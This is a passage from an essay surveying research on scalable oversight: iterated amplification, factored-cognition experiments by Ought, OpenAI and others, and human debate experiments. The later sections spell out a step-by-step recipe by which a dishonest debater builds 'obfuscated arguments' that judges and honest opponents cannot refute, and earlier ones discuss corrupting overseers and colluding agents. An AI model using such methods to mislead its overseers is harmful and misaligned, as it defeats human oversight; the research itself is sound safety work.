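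The ensemble could not meet that standard unless developers found a way to compress it, perhaps by training one model to stand in for all million predictors. Christiano had given up on this by the time he answered Yudkowsky. MIRI researchers had persuaded him that specifying an honest predictor takes a fair number of extra bits of information. Each extra bit doubles the number of predictors needed to be reasonably sure of including an honest one. Twenty extra bits would require about a million predictors, and he doubted that a million would be enough.

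Christiano had become more hopeful about verification (proofs of good behaviour) and transparency, two of his techniques for worst-case performance. Neither requires a million models, but both were still unsolved, so they would reduce the computation needed only if that research succeeded. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for his Alignment Newsletter, was somewhat optimistic about using interpretability to oversee a model but thought verification was unlikely to scale far enough. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* also describes Christiano as optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training, and MIRI as pessimistic. Yudkowsky nevertheless kept recommending that donors give Christiano as much money as he could use.

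### Small pieces or large ones

Amplification could also fall behind because of how it divides up work. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano made his case for showing each worker only pieces too small to carry an attack. William Saunders explained in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that this plan differs greatly from the version of amplification most readers had in mind. He gave the two versions names:

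- A **high-bandwidth overseer** is a person with between fifteen minutes and a day to work on a question. They can read as much of the input as time allows, along with their assistants' replies.
- A **low-bandwidth overseer** sees only inputs from a limited set. They can pass other information along to copies of themselves, but they cannot look at it.

Christiano speculated that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10^30 probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^8 possible two-word phrases, and 10^30 corresponds to phrases of about seven words. If the set were small enough, developers could record the person's response to every input and replace the person with a lookup table. At a minute per entry, one person would need about 190 years to check a table of 10^8 responses, so a large team could do it, but nobody could check 10^30. But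 Saunders pointed out that anyone who thinks many copies of a lookup table couldn't do a task should also think that many low-bandwidth overseers couldn't do it.

High-bandwidth overseers can use their common sense, and developers could already have tried some version of the scheme in 2018. But one copy might read a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, become corrupted, and corrupt others. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* added that this version looks plausibly safe even if nobody has solved such problems, so governments facing a war or economic competition might deploy it when they would have rejected something more obviously dangerous.

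Low-bandwidth overseers are harder to corrupt, but they lose any skill that depends on seeing the whole task. Wei Dai had used translation to argue that splitting a task into small pieces might not preserve corrigibility, and the same example shows how it might also reduce performance. Even if the overseer translated better than any machine, Dai could see only one way for a team working on fragments to match a neural translation program, which was to carry out the program's calculations by hand, ignoring what the words meant.

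The workers could instead try to rebuild the skill from explicit rules, asking whether a phrase is an idiom or which grammatical rule produced it. Dai objected that amplification might then have to learn a skill harder than translation itself. By 2018, machine learning systems could learn to translate, but as far as he knew they could not learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability.

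Christiano accepted that low-bandwidth overseers would translate less well. He suggested that they could learn to consult human translators safely, like any other outside resource. He also argued that amplification only had to find a good general method of learning from data, not recover everything a person had learned from experience. Developers could then apply that method to examples of translation.

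Christiano was more confident about vision, having played three rounds of a game like the one Irving's team played with a hidden photograph. A debater might say that the picture showed a cat because it had pointy ears, then support that claim by describing two lines that met at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could check. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and he took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images by working from the pixels upward. However, three informal games are weak evidence. A picture of a cat also has visible parts that people can describe, and it is less clear that a fluent speaker's sense of a sentence has parts they can describe.

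Saunders became more nervous about the approach after working through these differences. In the low-bandwidth version, as he described it, people first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from that reasoning. He also warned readers against counting the evidence twice, because the high-bandwidth version is easier to understand and feels more plausible, but Christiano's confidence was mostly in the low-bandwidth version.

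### Which unsafe AI does it have to match?

Christiano's answer to the translation problem depended partly on what he had promised amplification would do. In the long term, he wanted to find a safe counterpart to each powerful AI technique, one that worked nearly as well as the original. At the time, he was trying to match only two forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. One form learns directly which actions score well. The other, used by DeepMind's AlphaZero, also plans ahead. He chose them because he thought they were the most likely route to powerful AI in the short term and especially hard to align. He was not yet trying to match systems that copy a human expert, which use a different technique with different problems.

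Dai thought this moved the boundary in a way that hid the difficulty. A rival could run iterated amplification without cutting tasks into such small pieces, and its system would keep the translator's skill. If Christiano's target excluded that system, Dai asked, "aren't you 'cheating'" by letting the safe AI use techniques that its competitors are not allowed to use? He pointed out that Cotra's summary had encouraged people to hope for an AI that was both aligned and state of the art. As he understood it, amplification could achieve at most one of these, depending on the size of the pieces.

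Christiano replied that he was offering a replacement for particular dangerous techniques, and that developers who used other sources of power would have to make those safe themselves. For example, a message from aliens might contain a brilliant but treacherous AI design, and no method for aligning reinforcement learning would make it safe. Human expertise could pose a similar problem if learning from people's full behaviour also meant learning their harmful behaviour. He suggested asking whether a human who was secure against attacks would face the same difficulty. If so, he considered it outside the problem he was trying to solve. He agreed that he should have stated the problem more carefully.

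Dai was not sure the new boundary could hold, because a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner could learn to write programs and then build or imitate any other kind of AI. Matching everything it might do would still mean matching every AI technique. Christiano answered that he needed to match only the optimization done by the learning algorithm, not whatever the trained agent later decided to do. His aligned agent could make the same decisions, and it would at least be trying to make them safely.

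That makes the target clearer and means poor translation does not by itself refute the approach. It also makes success less valuable, because the race Christiano worried about is between whole AI systems, and developers choose whichever techniques work. He accepted that the problem would return with each new design, and that people could solve it once and still die because their AI failed to solve the next version. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's estimate that AI risk would reduce the future's expected value by only 10–20%. Christiano nonetheless gave Dai the largest prize, $5,000, for his post on learning corrigibility in small pieces and the discussion around it.

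### Creative insight and search

Another of Dai's examples still applied under Christiano's narrower target. After thinking about a problem for hours or years, a person may suddenly see a solution without knowing where it came from. Dai supposed that the brain had been searching through possible solutions, guided by habits of thought that the person could not observe. An overseer who cannot describe those habits cannot turn them into instructions for assistants. A reinforcement learner could develop its own habits through practice, so amplification would still have to match them.

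Christiano replied that amplification could search too. Dai objected that an exhaustive search would be exponentially slow. Each either-or choice in a design doubles the number of possibilities, so twenty choices give 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible designs, and thirty give more than a billion.

AlphaZero avoids this in the same way as AlphaGo Zero, by training its network on the results of small searches. Saunders proposed that amplification do likewise. With five choices in each search, it could work like this:

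1. Start with designs in which fifteen choices are already made, and try all 32 ways to make the last five. After many such searches, distil a model that can look at the first fifteen choices and estimate how good the best finished design would be.
2. Go back to designs with ten choices made. List the 32 ways to make the next five, and ask the first model about each. Distil the results into a second model.
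3. Go back to designs with five choices made, and use the second model to train a third in the same way.
4. Start a new design from nothing, list the 32 ways to make the first five choices, and ask the third model which is most promising.

The system then keeps the best option and repeats the search for the next five choices. Four searches of 32 options cover 128 in all, about one eight-thousandth of the full tree. Training takes many more searches, but each is equally small.

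This works only if the distilled model can recognise a promising start without trying every way to finish it. It must also judge designs it has never seen, and rarely be wrong. If each of the four searches had a 5% chance of discarding the best branch, the system would keep that branch through all four only 81% of the time. Some problems also give no feedback on partial solutions. Having the first fifteen digits of a password right does not help if you can only test whether the whole password works. Christiano was content for amplification to fail on such problems, provided that reinforcement learning failed too.

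Dai then described a case in which a useful pattern exists but amplification cannot use it. In the example, an agent is given a string of ones and zeros and must find another string that fits it. The agent has learned from short problems that the answer's first digit depends on whether the given string has an even or odd number of ones. Given a problem one digit longer, it asks one copy of itself to find an answer starting with 0 and another to find an answer starting with 1. The pattern saves neither copy any time, because each already has its first digit. The agent at the top could use the pattern to choose between the copies, but it does not know that it has learned the pattern.

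Saunders suggested that before searching a branch, the agent could also ask a copy how likely that branch was to contain an answer. The copy could use the trick without explaining it. This would speed up the average search but not the worst case. Dai replied that it worked only for tricks of a particular form. An agent might instead have learned a procedure that lists good guesses but does not neatly rate one branch against another. Saunders thought amplification did not need every trick, as long as enough of them carried over to longer problems. He conceded that at some levels of ability, an unsafe agent might solve problems that its safe counterpart could not, though he hoped better learning algorithms would close the gap.

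Even an efficient search could find answers that fool the people judging them, as Yudkowsky had warned. In the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano hoped to counter this by putting far more work into evaluating each proposed answer than into finding it. But the evaluators would also have to be secure against attack, so they too might have to work on small pieces of the task, and they could not rely on the expert judgement that the search was meant to replace.

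## Can hard problems be solved in small pieces?

Much of the dispute over amplification was about whether factored cognition works. Christiano had wanted to settle that by experiment, and Ought took on the experiments. Ought (2018) reported in July that it had not yet seriously tested the hypothesis and had run only informal trials with one user at a time. Group experiments began that autumn.

Hard problems can be solved in small pieces in a narrow sense, because any task that a computer can carry out splits into steps simple enough for almost anyone. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, had already shown this with a system that asks a person how to answer a question and reuses the person's actions when the same situation comes up again. He tried it on the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. After a person had worked through two short expressions,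 the system could evaluate every other expression without help. But following such steps is the blind computation Yudkowsky had warned about, and somebody has to write the program first. It is much less clear whether people can divide a problem that nobody has solved yet into pieces they understand.

### Short turns with people

In November and December 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Participants saw one question at a time from a tree of sub-questions, and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or write further sub-questions for others. SAT questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

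Ought (2018) thought its participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much each person could read and write would work better. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the difficult part. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, later acknowledged that its experiments had been small and had used people who already knew the research.

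In Ought's relay experiment, people worked on each problem one after another rather than in a tree. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers attempted puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) reported in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

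That result looks worse than it was. The problems would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes each, and 48 hours spread over 40 problems is only 72 minutes each. Even if splitting up the work had made it only three times slower, most of the problems would have gone unfinished. The longest chain, which ran to 41 players and almost seven hours, is more informative. It probably failed because of a one-line bug that nobody could find in ten minutes.

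A participant recalled that some documents had grown to ten pages, which took the whole turn to read. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The participant could do that job without understanding the whole problem, but somebody had to understand the problem well enough to see that the job was worth doing. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone. Goldhaber added in the comments that he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame, so he had learned little from the experiment about factored cognition in general.

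### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought next tested whether people could check an argument without seeing all of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert:

1. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false.
2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and supported each subclaim with quotes from the review.
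3. Another expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold.
5. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, with 2,722 judgments in all. When judges saw only the claims, they did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. It classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with the 51% it would have got right by rejecting them all.

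But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under another plausible rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method "brittle" even for short arguments. Ought also could not tell whether arguments with subclaims worked better than arguments that went straight from quotes to the claim, although it hoped eventually to show that accuracy rises with depth.

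Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, supported by quotes in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults. There were clues to this throughout the review, such as a mention that one of them was a college graduate, but no short quote could correct the impression. Ought believed that larger trees and written rebuttals would help, but had not yet tried either.

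### Summarising whole books

An OpenAI team managed by Christiano and Leike then tested a similar idea with a language model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels of more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book. People trained it by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. They could do this without reading the book, because they worked only from the passage or lower-level summaries being summarised. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

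For the main test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen, and paid two people to read each one. On a seven-point scale, the readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a six and more than 15% a five. A few were therefore about as good as human summaries, but the average was much worse, and many read like lists of events. Training on higher levels of the tree helped less than the team had hoped. A model trained only on the first section of each tree did about as well as one trained on all of it.

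Summarising a book is an easy case for factored cognition because nobody has to discover how to divide the task. A program can cut the book every few pages, and every piece needs the same kind of work. Even so, the pieces were not independent. Wu and colleagues had to show the model its summaries of earlier passages, and the model still made mistakes that a reader of the whole chapter would avoid. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. The team also pointed out that a theme such as growing resentment might disappear because each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

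The method also limits what the human supervisors can catch. During training, they judged each summary only against the text given to the model for that step. If a lower-level summary contained a mistake, a higher-level summary that repeated it could still get the highest rating. The final readers could notice such mistakes because they had read the books, but nobody would have done the equivalent in the situations amplification was meant for.

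### The problem of dividing the problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people did not need new experiments to see that factored cognition would fail, though he warned that he was deliberately giving a one-sided version of his intuitions. He said that companies have always had strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work well, and that anyone who has worked in one knows how badly they do it. In his view, most people in a bureaucracy mean well, but it can still be incompetent because good coordination is scarce.

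Wentworth's examples involved only two people. A business owner who wants a contract knows what the business needs, and a lawyer knows the law. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two could together. He had also seen product designers who could program do far better than designers working with a programmer. He thought people had not found a general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries to look for one.

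An engineer who commented on the argument explained why dividing the work can be so difficult. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip might disappear once somebody realised that the customer needed something slightly different. The members of a ten-person team therefore had to keep explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlapped heavily. In the engineer's view, replacing them with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time would ruin the project. A manager cannot cleanly divide the jobs in advance, because the team learns how to divide them by doing the work.

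Some work divides well, as production lines show, but Wentworth thought amplification needed most intellectual problems to divide well, including those in aligning AI. He also cited the relay experiment. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this matched the published account, but it matches only in part, because Goldhaber and Evans found that players had quickly built on one another's work in one of the solved problems.

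Wei Dai, who was also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth relied too heavily on human institutions. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency of organisations to people having different interests, whereas everyone in HCH has the same values. HCH also has unlimited free labour, so it can assign as many people as it likes to coordination. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have to find out what things cost and whose work was useful. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of coordination problems. This left Dai's point about free labour unanswered, because startups can't hire unlimited staff to coordinate their work.

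Rohin Shah made the strongest case that the experiments had not tested HCH. In an AI system, every worker can be a copy of the same model, so developers need to work out only once how the workers can collaborate well. Amplification would also involve far more workers than the relay's 103 players. If each agent can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of about 2^100 workers, or roughly 10^30. Shah had expected the relay to go badly before anyone played. He predicted that one of the problems would take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or over 250 hours of work (1,500 turns). He would have been more optimistic if turns had lasted 30 minutes.

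Wentworth accepted that copies could share a better way of working, but he thought advocates should make it central to their proposals and test it with people. He gave less weight to size. Bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow, and he saw no particular reason to expect enormous ones to be different. More workers also produce more mistaken messages, and the messages that travel furthest up the tree will be the most persuasive, whether or not they are true. Christiano had listed the same danger in his 2018 reply to Yudkowsky.

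The replies explain why an experiment with a few dozen people working ten minutes each could not refute HCH. They also make the hypothesis harder to support, because no experiment will ever have 10^30 workers. Researchers can still test whether a system improves as they add workers and give them a well-designed routine, and language models have made such tests cheap to run.

### A million small steps

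Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a language model on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Language models that write out the whole solution in a single response usually fail beyond five or six disks. The researchers instead used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position.

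The system made several calls for each move and waited until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

where k is the required lead. Suppose that p is 0.999. Without voting, the chance of making a million moves without a mistake is practically zero. A lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. In the actual run, the system solved the puzzle without a single error. The expected cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, but it rises exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each call, because long answers rarely match exactly.

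This is good evidence that a very large number of small contributions can add up to a reliable result. However, the researchers decided in advance what counted as a step and gave every call a complete strategy. They tested execution (following a plan), which they distinguished from insight (coming up with one). A short program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues described finding good decompositions automatically as an open question. They reported promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the agents proposed ways to split the problem and voted on them. People have known good ways to split multiplication for centuries, so this is still far from dividing a problem that nobody understands.

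Even with a known strategy, the method can fail on a much shorter task. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places on a one-row board by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, which is 143 with 11 pieces a side and 168 with 12. Working one move at a time with voting, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 pieces a side but only 16% of those with 12.

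Voting failed because the mistakes were systematic. The model got most moves right almost every time, but on a few it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Under the formula above, if the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote, it is first to a three-vote lead only 23% of the time and first to a ten-vote lead less than 2% of the time. Requiring a larger lead therefore makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Each call receives only the current position, so later calls cannot detect the mistake.

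Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, restores some of the context. When several calls disagree about a move, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The system discards plans that contradict moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the remaining plans. With 12 pieces a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56%. With 13, it solved 76% of the puzzles, while working strictly one move at a time solved none. The best size for a subproblem was therefore larger than the smallest possible one, and it depended on where the model was weak. Different models struggled with different moves, so a mixed team might do better than copies of one model. This is a difficulty for HCH, in which every worker is the same person with the same blind spots.

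These puzzles have a known right answer at every step, which makes competence easy to measure but leaves little room for hidden motives. Meyerson and colleagues argued that small steps could also make AI safer, because developers can restrict what each agent sees, audit its work, and use small, less dangerous models. They added that independent agents would find it harder to collude. They did not test these claims, for example by including an agent that was trying to cause harm. If copies of one model shared a harmful tendency, they could outvote the right answer without colluding, just as copies of o4-mini did when they shared a mistake.

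## Can a dishonest debater hide an error that nobody can find?

Voting among copies of a model fails when every copy makes the same mistake. Debate relies instead on an opponent who gains by finding the mistake and showing it to the judge. In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang tested this at OpenAI with people in every role. Barnes explained to Filan that debate was easier to test than factored cognition because simulating a tree of 30 questions takes 30 people who haven't seen one another's work, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge.

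In *Writeup*, their early 2020 report, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared the problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays for whatever answers look good, the physicist has an incentive to be lazy and wrong. Rules that let laypeople reward experts only for good answers might also work for training AI systems that know more than their supervisors. If no such rules worked on human experts, training those systems would probably be difficult too.

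The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and melting doesn't change the ice's weight. The team wanted questions that its debaters understood well but that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. It had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody on the team could explain why.

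One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. It had originally planned to show transcripts to many online workers and measure whether debate improved their accuracy. But debates kept failing even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so the team took on the more ambitious goal of finding rules that gave honesty a clear, systematic advantage.

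### Pinning down the liar

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The dishonest debater could usually avoid awkward questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question, then asked a different one. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer, and the debaters resorted to repeating their most persuasive points.

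If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, even an attentive layperson cannot tell which accusation to investigate. The debaters do know, so the team designed rules that used their knowledge. In each round, both debaters wrote two to four supporting claims in no more than 250 characters, then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate.

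The format narrows a dispute much as the 2018 prime-counting game did. If a dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, the judge may need to check only the numbers from 6 to 10 after two rounds of objections.

Liars could also make several true claims that together gave a false impression. The team therefore let debaters dispute whether the claims in a round supported the answer, as well as whether each claim was correct. Both sides wrote at the same time, because the debater who chose how to frame a problem often gained an advantage.

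### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Narrowing the debate removed context, which made it easier to exploit words with more than one meaning. One liar argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this does not imply a spill. If the phrase includes the trapped air, a larger displacement would cause a spill, but the displacement does not increase. The liar could defend whichever step the honest debater attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true.

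Explaining this trick in 250 characters did not work reliably. Barnes told Filan that she wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, but a debate could go in too many directions for anyone to write all those claims down. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater from earlier in the debate, which would not know what had happened since.

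The team called this cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of it, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning:

- If it consistently answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion that water will spill.
- If it consistently answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
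- If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters needed a substitute. They could agree to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer was surprising, or they could bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. In one proposed version, a team won outright if it could tell the teammate's answer from the original debater's. A commenter pointed out that a losing team should always try this, because even a blind guess would be right half the time.

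Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about cross-examination but thought it might make training unstable. A debater would have to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model, while staying consistent with other copies of itself. They thought the resulting game had no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to change its own.

### Paying to choose the topic

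Someone still had to decide which objection the next round would be about. If the rules chose at random between the two debaters' preferences, the liar could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to evaluate. Barnes was as worried about liars forcing draws as about liars winning, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

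The team's solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose the topic. This works because the honest debater knows where the error is. Suppose each choice loses one point and winning earns 20. An honest debater who has spotted an error ten levels down can choose the topic at every level and still finish ten points ahead. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument can also keep choosing, but will never reach an error. If neither side wants to give up points, the debate ends.

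Probabilities caused another problem. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. The honest debater gives that figure, while the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever's estimate was closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time. The team therefore adopted a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

One such rule gives each debater the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. The liar finishes about 0.03 points ahead when the event happens, but about 7.6 points behind when it doesn't, because they gave that outcome a probability of only 0.01% instead of 2%. Over 100 such questions, the liar would typically gain about 3 points and lose about 15.

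The team also had to find judges who paid attention but did not already know the answers. Workers hired online often made careless judgements. The team began to accept only those who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to look for flaws in the debate rules. She wanted people who knew physics, were skilled at deception, and expected some dishonest strategy to win. They would face trained honest debaters, and the judges would have five minutes to assess the final round. She planned to start with a small pilot and perhaps offer prizes later if nobody found a serious problem.

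### Arguments too long for either debater

The team already knew of one weakness in its rules, which treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not find a flaw in it. Barnes had discovered this weakness while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that the pressures, and therefore the distances, would differ. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

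A judge might still have found the perpetual-motion argument more convincing. But the team wanted debates to depend on one small claim, because asking a judge to weigh two large arguments seemed less likely to work in unfamiliar subjects.

Barnes and colleagues gave a more exact example, also about counting. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of the range had a false count. Suppose instead that the debaters know the correct total but can count exactly only over short ranges, and must estimate the counts for longer ones. Alice claims a total 16 too high and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about eight too high and each quarter about four. Bob's estimates are too rough to reveal the difference, so he has to choose halves at random. After 14 halvings there are 16,384 short ranges, and roughly 16 have false counts. Bob would reach one about once in a thousand debates.

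### How to build an obfuscated argument

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters could often create this situation deliberately, even when debating ordinary physics. They called the result an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but the argument is so long and contains so few errors that neither can locate one. The recipe is roughly as follows:

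1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help you substantially if you could assume it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each part in the same way, and repeat.

The opponent must attack either the subclaim or the step from the subclaim to the answer. If the subclaim is true, attacking it fails. If the subclaim is false and the opponent attacks the step instead, the liar can keep assuming the subclaim. After several rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

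Formal logic makes the recipe exact. The statement "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose that F is false and the liar has to defend it. The liar picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

- A
- A ⇒ F

Together these claims imply F, so the judge cannot object to the structure of the argument. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. The false claim is A ⇒ F if A is true, and A otherwise.

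From then on, the liar can defend any claim G by picking a new statement C, also 50% likely, and claiming:

- C ⇒ G
- (C ⇒ G) ⇒ G

If G is true, C ⇒ G and (C ⇒ G) ⇒ G are both true. If G is false, exactly one of them is false, the first when C is true and the second when C is false. Repeated splitting therefore doubles the number of claims at each level, but if the original claim is false, each level still contains only one error.

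After ten levels, the argument has 2^10 = 1,024 claims at the bottom, and only one is false. Checking ten at random finds the error about 1% of the time, and an even chance of finding it requires checking 512. A debate follows only one path, so an honest debater who guesses at every split reaches the error about 0.1% of the time. The dishonest debater has to write out only the claims along that path, which means two per round, or 20 in all.

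The earlier fixes fail against obfuscation because they all assume that the honest debater knows where to look. Cross-examination can establish what each claim means without revealing which one is false, and the honest debater would be taking a penalty to choose topics by guesswork.

### A number that is hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The primes are extremely hard to find, but a quick test can show that the number isn't prime itself. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, and supports this with the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The liar says that it has none, and chooses a number X so that the debaters consider a factor about as likely to lie below X as above it. The liar then makes two claims:

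- There is no prime factor less than X.
- There is no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which without making progress towards factoring RSA-2048. The liar can make the same complaint, insisting that the honest side's proof of the test contains a mistake somewhere. The honest argument is correct at every step and the dishonest one at nearly every step, so the judge sees almost the same thing in both cases as the debate narrows. One debater defends a small claim, and the other says that it is probably true but has a small chance of being false.

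Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a fairly short proof are much easier to find than factors of an enormous number. If the liar cannot find a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that there is none, whereas nobody would expect the honest debater to find the factors. Judges could learn to reject arguments like the liar's. A commenter asked why the judge could not check every step of the honest argument, and Barnes told Filan that the proof would indeed be short in this case. The difficult cases are those where the honest argument is also long, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

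### Long honest arguments

The team wrote obfuscated arguments for several physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The only obvious way to find the flaw in these arguments was to inspect every step. A commenter noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater had spread doubt equally over the steps. Anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false could have done the same, so the honest debater's knowledge of physics had not helped to locate the error.

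Judges could not identify dishonest arguments by length alone. When the team wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, one had about 30 steps before it was half finished. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest debater, which the team thought was probably unreasonable. An argument with 60 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, has only about a 55% chance of being free of errors.

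This makes it hard to choose a rule for arguments that nobody has refuted. If judges accept them, liars can win with obfuscated arguments. If judges reject them whenever the opponent insists there is an error somewhere, liars can defeat any long honest argument by making that accusation. If judges call such debates a draw, liars can make the method useless.

The evidence that dishonest debaters can do this in practice is suggestive at best. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for her work. The team had devised several of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them in general. Barnes was pessimistic herself, but said they had not established this firmly enough that other people should necessarily believe it. The team also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes and Christiano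 presented worked examples and a general recipe, but did not run a controlled trial comparing how often honest and dishonest debaters won.

### What limited debaters can prove

The logical version of the problem, which does not depend on those examples, shows that the 2018 complexity results relied heavily on debaters having unlimited computing power. Such debaters could work out whether A was true, or factor RSA-2048, and would always know which claim to attack.

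Cross-examination had made the theoretical result stronger. Barnes and her colleagues proved that, with it, ideal debaters could convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any question in NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE. In NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, a "yes" answer comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in exponential time, but the evidence may be far too long for the judge to read. Cross-examination helps because the isolated copies must answer as if they had settled all the evidence in advance. An ideal opponent can find an inconsistency in that evidence and ask only about that.

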